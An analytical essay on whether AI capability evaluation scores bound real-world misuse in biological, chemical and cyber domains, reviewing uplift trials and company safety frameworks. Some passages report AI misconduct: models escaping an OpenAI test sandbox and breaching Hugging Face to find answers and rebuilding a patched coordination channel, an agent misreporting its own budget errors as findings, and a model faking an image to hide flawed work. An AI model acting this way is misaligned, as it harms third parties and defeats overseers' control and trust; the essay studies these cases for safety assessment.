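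Gupta and colleagues applied the framework to a model before its release, with 527 participants. They found material uplift only in the radiological part. The developer then trained the model further to reduce the risk and updated its content filters. When the developer repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The chemical results are the most useful for judging scores from tests of a model alone. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical conversations they sampled and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. A developer that had measured only the quality of the instructions could not have detected this difference.

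The decision rule is better at avoiding false alarms than at catching every real effect. If a model does help, and each of the two comparisons independently has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The rule also compares averages, which can hide large benefits to a few people. If the model raises the accuracy scores of 2% of participants by five points on a scale from 0 to 10 and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by 0.1 points, a tenth of what the rule requires. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings of their likely success are expert predictions.

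### Newer models, skilled users and agents

A critic could accept all these results and still not be reassured. The results mostly describe typical users of 2025 models, but the danger may come from a few highly skilled people with better models. AI agents also now do much of the work that those typical users had to do themselves.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which is a serious problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with poor prompts. The estimate that AI makes success on a typical task at most about 2.6 times as likely therefore applies to the older models and is not a limit on what novices could do with today's.

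Later trials have only partly filled the gap. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people on hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of them models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of those with AI met refusals, which would not have happened with an unrestricted model.

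In 2026, the developer Reflection ran a trial in which novices used either Kimi K3 or Reflection's own model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But the trial had few participants and one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A comparison between two models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

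The point about skilled users is harder to answer with existing trials. If one novice in a thousand is unusually good at getting help from AI, a group of 77 has only about a 7% chance of including one. METR calls for trials with experts but warns that these will be much harder to design and recruit for.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA-cloning experiments, suggests that an expert might get more from a model than its score indicates. GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete protocol, but with ten attempts it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. Its plans usually failed because they lacked checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely. Someone who can make those checks could pick out a good plan from several, or repair one that almost works, so 27% is probably far too low for that person. But the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues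 are a reason not to assume that experts will always use a model well.

Agents make it less safe to rely on users' mistakes. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. Someone with such a robot could avoid part of the manual work and the need to understand each step. Hacking may involve no manual work at all. When a model breaks into AISI's simulated networks by itself, a user with the same access only has to start it and wait, so the model's score is close to a lower bound on what even a careless user would get.

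Good answers from a model still don't ensure good results for its users. The medical study shows this for members of the public, and the chemical plans show it for people with some training. It applies wherever the user has to describe the problem, judge the advice or act on it. The score a model gets on its own is therefore not a lower bound on how well typical users do in such work, however recent the model.

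The physical work may also be a weaker obstacle than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

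## Does success on test tasks bound success in the real world?

An attacker who uses a model exactly as well as the testers did could score at least as high on the test, but the crime they want to commit is a different task. The score is a lower bound on their real-world success if every attempt that passes the test would also succeed in the real world, and an upper bound if every attempt that fails the test would also fail in the real world. Most proxy tasks meet neither condition, because they are easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others.

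### Where a proxy is easier, and where it is harder

A hacking exercise has a clear goal, and its designers have usually made sure that someone can reach it. A criminal, by contrast, may spend weeks on a network that has no usable flaw. In most exercises nobody is defending the network, a program marks the answer at once, and a failed attempt has no consequences.

Being able to retry after a failure can by itself make a large difference to whether a model succeeds. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking workflows, had each model attempt 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, a model called Sol completed 20 tasks at least once but only 8 every time. Gemini completed 19 at least once but none every time, while Opus completed 17 at least once and 6 every time. A thief who could retry after each failure might therefore prefer Gemini to Opus, but Opus would be the better choice if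 the first mistake froze the account, because it was more likely to complete the same task twice in a row (33% against 24%).

Other features of tests make them harder than a real attack. Testers often cut off internet access, set a short time limit and leave the model to work alone. A real attacker can look things up, ask an accomplice or buy a stolen password. Attackers can also choose among many targets. If a method works on only 2% of companies, it will probably fail against the single network in a test. But someone who tries it on 100 companies has an 87% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent.

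These differences don't cancel out predictably. A test with no defenders and no internet connection could give a score that is too high for one kind of attack and too low for another.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Serious attacks usually take several steps, all of which have to work. Take an attack with five steps, and an attacker who succeeds at each of them 80% of the time with the model's help. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing all five is

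$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

Testers who examined the steps separately would report 80%, more than twice the true rate.

Now give the attacker a helper, perhaps a friend or a second model, who repairs half of the failures. Each step then succeeds $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 90\%$ of the time, and the whole attack succeeds

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. A full rehearsal without the helper would have given 33%, which is far too low, while the separate tests would have given 80%, which is still too high.

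Both results depend on the steps being independent. Without that assumption, the success rates of the steps fix the result only loosely. If step $i$ succeeds in a share $p_i$ of attempts, the share $P$ in which all of them succeed can be anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If each of five steps has an 80% success rate, the success rate for the whole attack can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the same fifth of attempts fails at every step, perhaps because one attacker in five can't do any of them. It is 0% if a different fifth fails at each step, because every attempt then fails at some step.

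Real attacks are likely to be less extreme, but the departures from independence can still be large. Attackers differ in skill. If half of them succeed at each of five steps 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, the average for each step is still 80%, but 44% of attacks succeed. Errors that carry over from one step to the next have the opposite effect. A test of a single step normally starts from correct materials, whereas each step of a real attack starts from whatever the last one produced. If that lowers the success rate by ten points at each step, from 80% at the first to 40% at the fifth, only 7% of attacks succeed.

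| Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time in separate tests | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| Attackers differ in skill (95% or 65% at each step) | 44% |
| Errors carry over, costing ten points at each step | 7% |
| The steps are independent and a helper repairs half the failures | 59% |
| The steps are independent and the attacker gets three tries at each | 96% |

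The last row assumes that the attacker notices each failure and can start the step again at no cost.

Experiments with AI agents show that lengthening a task can lower the success rate by more than it would if each step succeeded or failed independently. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested agents on simulated scientific investigations at several levels. Each stage at the top level was no harder than at the level below, but the investigations were longer, and older records dropped out of the text the model could still read. On one family of problems, the success rate of a smaller model called Flash fell from 96% at the lower level to 6% at the top. If the stages had been independent and equally hard, a fall that large would have required about 69 times as many stages.

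A developer who had extrapolated from the shorter investigations would have badly overestimated Flash's performance on the longer ones. More capable models may not share this weakness. Across all levels, Sol, which is more capable than Flash, solved 71 of 84 investigations, while Flash solved 32 and the researchers' reference solver solved 79.

### What ordinary work can show

Nobody can ethically check a proxy for a biological attack against a real one. The closest evidence comes from ordinary jobs, where an employer or client can judge whether the work is usable.

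Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. These conditions remove several of the advantages models usually have on benchmarks, but they also mean that no colleague could correct the model halfway through.

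In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Human evaluators make the same mistake when they treat a result from a model given too small a budget as a limit on its ability.

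The overall verdict was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's results probably make the models look somewhat less useful than they are. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When testers drop the tasks that models have mastered, the average covers only the tasks that remain.

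Automatic marking can also hide the gap between a test and real work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients had paid a total of $144,000. Human reviewers judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the organisers tried AI judges instead, the scores were around 20% for both models, almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus.

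The judges ranked the models in the right order, so they might be good enough for tracking progress. But their absolute scores were inaccurate, and a bound requires accurate absolute scores. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and AI agents do that kind of work badly.

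Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the same index, but reviewers had assessed only 218 of its 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, so that is a sound lower bound on its score for the full set. We can't calculate a lower bound this way when the missing evidence concerns a different kind of task.

Reliability on simple tasks matters too. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary questions, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a photograph of a neon sign. Unlike most benchmarks, which measure whether a model can solve a task once, this exam measures whether it can answer correctly every time, even when the question changes slightly.

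Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. A model that gets each of 100 independent steps right 98% of the time will get all of them right only 13% of the time, unless it or its user notices and corrects the mistakes.

### From freelance work to attacks

These findings show that a model can score high on a test and still produce unusable work, even when a person's skill at using the model plays no part. They don't establish how much to discount a score on dangerous tasks such as hacking or virology.

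One reason is that an attacker's standards differ from an employer's. Epoch and the freelance clients wanted clear, polished work, and would have rejected a chart that was accurate but cluttered. A criminal doesn't care how untidy an exploit is if it works. A hacker also tends to find out quickly whether a step has worked, and Hong, Burnham and Bye found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. The gap between success on tests and in the real world may therefore be smaller for breaking into a computer than for writing a research report.

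Planning a biological attack looks more like the open-ended work. The planner has to choose among approaches, interpret ambiguous results and wait days to learn whether an experiment has failed. A model that mistakes a fault in its own set-up for a discovery, as Astra did, could waste months of someone's time. This comparison is a judgement based on what the tasks involve, since neither Epoch nor the freelance index tested anything dangerous.

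Attackers may also tolerate more failures than employers do. An agent that fails at five out of six jobs is no use to most businesses, but it might satisfy an attacker with hundreds of potential victims.

### Testing one step or rehearsing the attack

Developers try to narrow the gap between test results and real-world success by choosing tests that fit a particular route to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three approaches. A relative capability assessment, which takes the fewest resources, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. It provides no new evidence about the real world and relies on the earlier judgement. The other two approaches are meant to measure progress towards the harm itself.

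A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that attackers lack. It relies on the fact that an attack that depends on several steps can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. If an attacker with the model gets past the bottleneck only 5% of the time, at most 5% of attacks will succeed, however good the model is at everything else. A low score is therefore informative, provided that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed and the step really is necessary.

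The experts may have picked the wrong step to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails to come up with ideas for new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. It also warns that testing models one at a time misses what they can do in combination. An attacker might use one model to generate ideas and another to help carry them out, getting past bottlenecks that would stop either model alone.

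A high score on a bottleneck is much less informative about real-world success. If the model gets the attacker past the bottleneck 90% of the time and the other four steps each succeed 95% of the time, about 73% of attacks succeed. If the other four steps each succeed only 20% of the time, about 0.14% do. Both rates are below 90%, so the bottleneck score isn't a lower bound on either.

In a threat simulation, people or models work through a substantial part of the attack from end to end, using safe substitutes for the dangerous materials. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a simulation of this kind. Because participants do the steps in sequence, the simulation includes errors that carry over from one step to the next, and the researchers don't have to assume they have identified the right bottleneck. They can also use the results to calibrate cheaper tests, by checking what score on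 a bottleneck test goes with success in the simulation.

Even a good simulation can overestimate or underestimate real-world success. The organisers decide what the participants should make, and give them a laboratory and the materials. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a malicious person would have to manage all of that alone, so the simulated success rate tends to be too high. But a failure may reflect the study's design, and a slightly different scenario or a larger group might have produced successes. Simulations are also expensive, and the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general instead of repeating them for every release.

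To estimate risk from a simulation, researchers have to add numbers that no model test provides, including how many people might attempt the attack and how likely they are to get the materials. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no consensus on how to do this. Some researchers ask experts and forecasters, so the risk estimate depends heavily on their answers.

### An actor's remaining distance to harm

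How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. The harmful outcome lies beyond a gate, whose height represents how hard the outcome is to reach. States, criminal groups and experts already have some rungs, such as money, staff, equipment or access. An AI model can add others by writing code, explaining a method or finding out why an experiment failed. Testers should try to measure the distance that remains between the top of the ladder and the gate.

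Evaluators need to report more than a score. CSIS wants them to state the outcome, the actor, the actor's existing resources and the obstacle that the model weakens. They should also record what human work and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

The value of improving one step in a chain depends on the other steps. The ladder is a helpful picture, but it suggests that every new rung brings the attacker closer by a fixed amount. A model that raised someone's chance of designing a workable nuclear weapon from 1% to 90% would make no difference if they had no way of getting enriched uranium. A smaller improvement might matter a great deal to a state with reactors, engineers and a supply of fuel. Allison and Herzog (2025), whose work CSIS summarises, argue that AI could lower the remaining technical barriers for such states.

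The same arithmetic helps explain why a model's help with planning may not show up in laboratory results. CSIS reports that in AISI's study of protocols for recovering a virus, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. If 20% of people could write one with the internet alone, 54% could with the model. If the remaining steps had a combined 5% chance of success, the model would raise the overall success rate from 1% to 2.7%. That is a large relative increase, but a trial with about 75 people in each group would be unlikely to detect it.

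A well-equipped laboratory can also be almost certain of getting a working design from a model whose designs usually fail, because it can test many of them. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, they synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A success rate of just over 5% would look poor as a test score, but the laboratory only needed to identify the designs that worked. Someone who made only ten would have had about a 42% chance of getting at least one that worked, if the designs succeed or fail independently. The project also needed specialists, purpose-trained models and commercial-scale DNA synthesis, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

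### A break-in outside the test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment. According to the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained internet access and broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the evaluation's solutions.

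The models successfully attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without step-by-step human direction. Nobody had asked them to, so this was not misuse. The attack weakens the objection that exercises prove nothing about live systems, at least for models with the access and computing power that these had. But a single incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own arrangements. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had found models using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and the models rebuilt the channel within days.

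The incident also shows how one evaluation can both overstate and understate what models can do. If OpenAI had counted the answers taken from Hugging Face as solutions, the score would have overstated the models' ability to solve the exercises. But the exercises didn't include breaking out of the test and into another company, so a low score would have badly understated what the models could do outside the test.

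Records of deliberate misuse would be more direct evidence, but they rarely include the number of failed attempts. Ten known successes could come from 100 attempts or from 10,000, which would put the success rate at 10% or 0.1%. Some successful attacks also go undetected, and investigators can't always tell which model the attacker used or whether the attack would have failed without it. A published case can prove that an attack is possible with a particular model, even if every earlier test suggested otherwise, but the absence of published cases is much weaker evidence that the tests overstated the danger.

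## Which capability do company frameworks and regulators say they measure?

A developer has to choose safeguards before anyone has used its new model in an attack, so it relies on test scores and a written policy, often called a frontier safety framework, that links levels of ability to safeguards. Some of these policies also specify how hard testers should try and whose efforts they should imitate. Those instructions are the best evidence of which reference capability a company has in mind, though a company rarely refers to only one.

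### OpenAI's adversary and OpenAI's lower bound

Section 3.1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that tests should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might cause the harm, and how) could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. This aim is narrower than the introduction's promise to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", which sounds like maximum capability. The testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model.

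In the next paragraph, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation a lower bound on "capabilities that may emerge in real world use and misuse", because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. The people who use and misuse a model include many besides the adversary in the threat model, and they have months or years to find better methods. Write $F_0$ for the procedures open to that adversary on the day of the test, and $F_1$ for the procedures open to anyone who uses the model later. Section 3.1 then contains two claims about the same score:

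$$V(e) \approx C(F_0) \quad\text{and}\quad V(e) \le C(F_1)$$

An approximation can be too high or too low, so the claim on the left doesn't establish the one on the right. Suppose the non-refusing version completes 60% of the tasks. Users of the public version have to get past its refusals and can complete at most 35%, until a better scaffold raises that to 50% a year later. Elicitation has improved, as OpenAI expected, but 60% is still too high to be a lower bound on what these users can achieve. The bound holds if some users can remove the refusals, through a jailbreak or because OpenAI has given them a less restricted version, since they can then run the testers' procedure.

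Progress in elicitation is a reason to expect users' results to rise, but the lower-bound claim also requires that they eventually reach the testers' score. They probably will on many tests. Wei and colleagues greatly improved a hacking agent for $36, and AISI found that scores were still rising at its token limits. But this has to be shown for each test and each kind of user.

A lower bound can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. When OpenAI's internal committee draws that conclusion from low scores, it is assuming that the testers did at least as well as an adversary would. OpenAI says its assessments allow for later improvements, but the chapter on measurement gives no figure for the allowance.

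### Anthropic's realistic attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set a more explicit standard. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" had to try and fail to get sufficiently useful results from the model. They were to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test versions without safety training. They would also consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. At a minimum, they would do some basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

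The word "extrapolate" allows testers to do less than attackers, provided that they can estimate the difference. In AISI's example, a model gains about 5.4 points each time its token budget doubles. If testers measure a score of 30% and expect a realistic attacker to use eight times as many tokens, they could add the gain from three doublings and estimate 46%. The 30% is a lower bound for any attacker who can repeat the test, but the 46% is a forecast that could be too high or too low, because no procedure has produced it.

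Who counts as a realistic attacker depends on the threshold. One threshold in version 2.2 concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources and teams of experts. For the less skilled group, Anthropic explained that the danger came from many people reaching an unguarded model, more probably through a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) than through theft. Someone with such a jailbreak has roughly what the testers had, so in this threat model using a non-refusing version gives testers little advantage over attackers.

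Version 2.2 also looked ahead. Anthropic left headroom for the possibility that customers would modify the model with its own fine-tuning products, or that thieves would improve it in the months after the test. If the company tests at time $t$ and expects to test again at $t'$, and if $T$ is the capability threshold, it needed to show that

$$C(F_{t'}) < T$$

where $F_{t'}$ contains the procedures that realistic attackers will have by the later date. The reference is thus the attacker's capability over the whole period until the next test. It leaves out surprising advances, and methods that need confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. That exclusion makes sense for amateurs but is awkward for the threshold about states, which may well have both.

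Either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or the passing of six months could trigger a new round of comprehensive tests. Effective compute, like the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues, expresses better performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. The six-month limit accounted for new elicitation methods, which Anthropic tracked by calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts of the improvement before the next round, and conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

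### What Anthropic removed, and what it kept

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, shows the company moving away from fixed rules. The original policy of September 2023 included specifics such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. It had found that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

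Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threat models, the evidence about the models' capabilities, including evaluations, the safeguards, and an argument for a conclusion about the remaining risk. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. But the elicitation standard, including the test against realistic attackers and the minimum fine-tuning, now appears in the policy only as history in the changelog. Anthropic may still apply it in practice or include it in the separate compliance frameworks that cover its legal obligations.

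The thresholds now describe a realistic attacker. One of Anthropic's covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

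In a December 2025 assessment of company frameworks, outside reviewers gave 75% to a policy that tied elicitation effort to attackers' resources, and asked what resources the company had in mind. Version 3.4 answers this with at least one budget and one level of training. But the policy no longer requires testers to try as hard as a team with those resources would, so readers have to check each Risk Report to see how hard the testers tried.

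One argument for the change is that a rule requiring a certain kind of fine-tuning in 2024 might require the wrong work in 2026, while testers can explain in a report which methods they chose and why. For some reports on highly capable models, Anthropic must also commission outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and they could object to a weak effort. But they have no written standard to judge it against, so a company that tested lightly and reported this candidly could still comply.

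### Google's likely systems

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, starts from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. For each route, Google defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for harm to occur by that route. Google's early warning evaluations test how close a model is to that level, and a model should trigger an alert threshold before it can reach the critical level between assessments.

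Google's testers try to add suitable scaffolds, computing time and other aids to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This is closer to measuring $W$, the result that people would get on average, than $C(F)$, the best they could get. A powerful scaffold that few people would think of belongs in a test of what attackers could do, but perhaps not in a test of what they are likely to do.

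It also matters who is likely to build the system. If each of 100 attackers independently has a 5% chance of building a particular scaffold, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Google ties the phrase to the specific threats and scenarios behind each critical level, which gives testers some guidance, but the passage doesn't specify whether they should consider the typical attacker or the most inventive one.

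Google counts a model that reaches none of its critical levels as an acceptable risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required". Testing the model in the systems people are likely to build can't fully support that claim, because it might fail in all of them and succeed in one that nobody expected. Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says that its evaluations must therefore be conservative. The safety buffer below each critical level has to cover both that extra effort and the progress that models make between assessments.

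### Thresholds that name no attacker

The thresholds within one framework refer to different people, so even a clear rule for testers would leave some confusion. The table lists five thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Whose success counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
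| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert creating a new threat, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | None stated |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model itself, with tools | None stated |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |

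OpenAI defines Critical in cybersecurity partly as the ability of a model with tools to find and develop working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. This definition mentions no adversary and concerns the most that the model and its tools can do. To show that a model falls short of it, testers would have to get as much out of the model as the best possible procedure would, not just as much as some adversary could. The testing rule in section 3.1 refers to an adversary, so it suits the novice in the top row much better than it suits this threshold.

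### The company as its own test subject

AI research is a special case because developers use their models for it every day. Google says in a note that it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. When it assesses whether a model can greatly speed up AI research, it may therefore consider its own progress as well as test scores.

This argument is good but limited. Google's staff work on real research with deadlines, so nobody has to guess how a score on a proxy task would carry over. They also have access to the model, the computing power and the expertise. If Google is the actor that matters, whatever its researchers have achieved with the model is a lower bound on what Google could achieve.

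Google's own experience is less convincing as an upper bound on what others could do. What its researchers have achieved may be well below what they could achieve once they learn to use a new model, and evidence from past progress arrives late. An attacker may also differ in more than effort. A rival who stole the weights might have better research software, or combine the model with another of its own. Google's assumption would have to cover those differences too for its experience to provide an upper bound.

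OpenAI and Anthropic also define some thresholds in terms of their own research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take about four weeks each, a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it can be observed only after the acceleration has happened.

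Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and research by AI is a plausible cause of much of it. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, it would instead grow by a factor of $9^2$, or 81.

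In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that large uplift alone does not cross this threshold. If AI tools made research much faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. An experiment comparing researchers with and without the model could therefore find a large effect and still be weak evidence of whether this part of the threshold has been met. This part depends on the actual or expected pace of progress, so it is the closest measure in these frameworks to real-world success.

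### Three standards in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter combines three standards for elicitation, which can differ in what they require.

Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, to reduce the risk that testers miss abilities or that the model deceives them. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, and they must match the context in which people are expected to use the model, including comparable scaffolds and tools. To determine that context, they look at the products planned for the model and those already built on similar models.

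The state of the art is the best that people know how to do at a given date, which approaches $C(A_t)$. The capability available to relevant misuse actors is an attacker's capability, $C(F)$. Expected use is narrower still and resembles Google's likely systems. Suppose that the best published methods get 70% from a model, a criminal group could get 40%, and the model gets 55% in the company's planned product. Testers who report 70% have satisfied all three standards. Their score is a valid lower bound on maximum capability, but a reader who sees only that score can't tell that it overstates what the criminals could get by 30 points.

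A regulator worried about missed dangers can tolerate that mistake, because a low score is reassuring if the testers really did at least as well as every relevant attacker. But that is hard to show. Testers who match an attacker's ability to elicit may still miss the attacker's best method, as the example of a thousand-to-one trick showed for red teams. A state with private data might also be ahead of what testers would recognise as the state of the art, in which case a developer could meet the first standard but not the second.

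The Code is still clearer about the attacker than most of the company texts. OpenAI's testers should approximate the adversary, and Anthropic's had to be able to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The Code requires signatories to match the relevant misuse actors, which an auditor could in principle check by comparing the signatories' budgets, tools and skills with those of the actors.

### OpenAI's documents of 2026

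OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It serves as the company's public framework under California's frontier AI law and as the public summary that the EU Code requires. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The May framework repeats the lower-bound sentence almost word for word. Its chapter on assessing risk omits the sentence that preceded it, about approximating what the adversary could extract. In that chapter, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations of the threats it has identified, and the fuller framework behind the public summary may include more about attackers. But someone who reads only that chapter learns that the score is a lower bound on capabilities in real-world use and misuse without being told whom the testers were trying to imitate.

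On the same page, OpenAI writes that some evaluations can "help rule out" that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This can be reconciled with the lower-bound view, on which success is strong evidence and failure is weak, if the test covers a bottleneck and better elicitation wouldn't have raised a low score much. The lower-bound sentence gives reason to doubt the second condition, so ruling out a threshold from a low score requires a safety margin. OpenAI says that it uses appropriate margins and treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

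The May framework also applies familiar capability levels to smaller harms. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the May framework covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats still has the same definition as the older High level, which is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat. A model could fall short of that definition and still contribute to an incident that kills 60 people. In cybersecurity, Tier 2 includes substantial help to small organisations, which the older definition did not mention.

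OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described some of the new procedures. The company now prepares safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

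These procedures treat the model itself as a possible attacker, which section 3.1 hardly considers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside their sealed environments, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. When the attacker is an AI model, testers can use that model directly and don't need a human stand-in. A successful escape gives a lower bound on what the model could do from that position, but a failed attempt is reassuring only if the model was really trying, and according to Mahran's theory, behaviour alone can't establish that.

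### Two system cards beside the framework

Companies describe how they intend to test in their frameworks and report what they did in system cards. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both come under its Preparedness Framework but give opposite conclusions about the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI wanted to show that GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold. It gave the model computing power and automatic checkers, though an ordinary adversary might lack both. That was the right choice, because the threshold isn't defined by what an adversary could do, and showing that a model is below it requires the tightest upper limit testers can get on the model's maximum capability.

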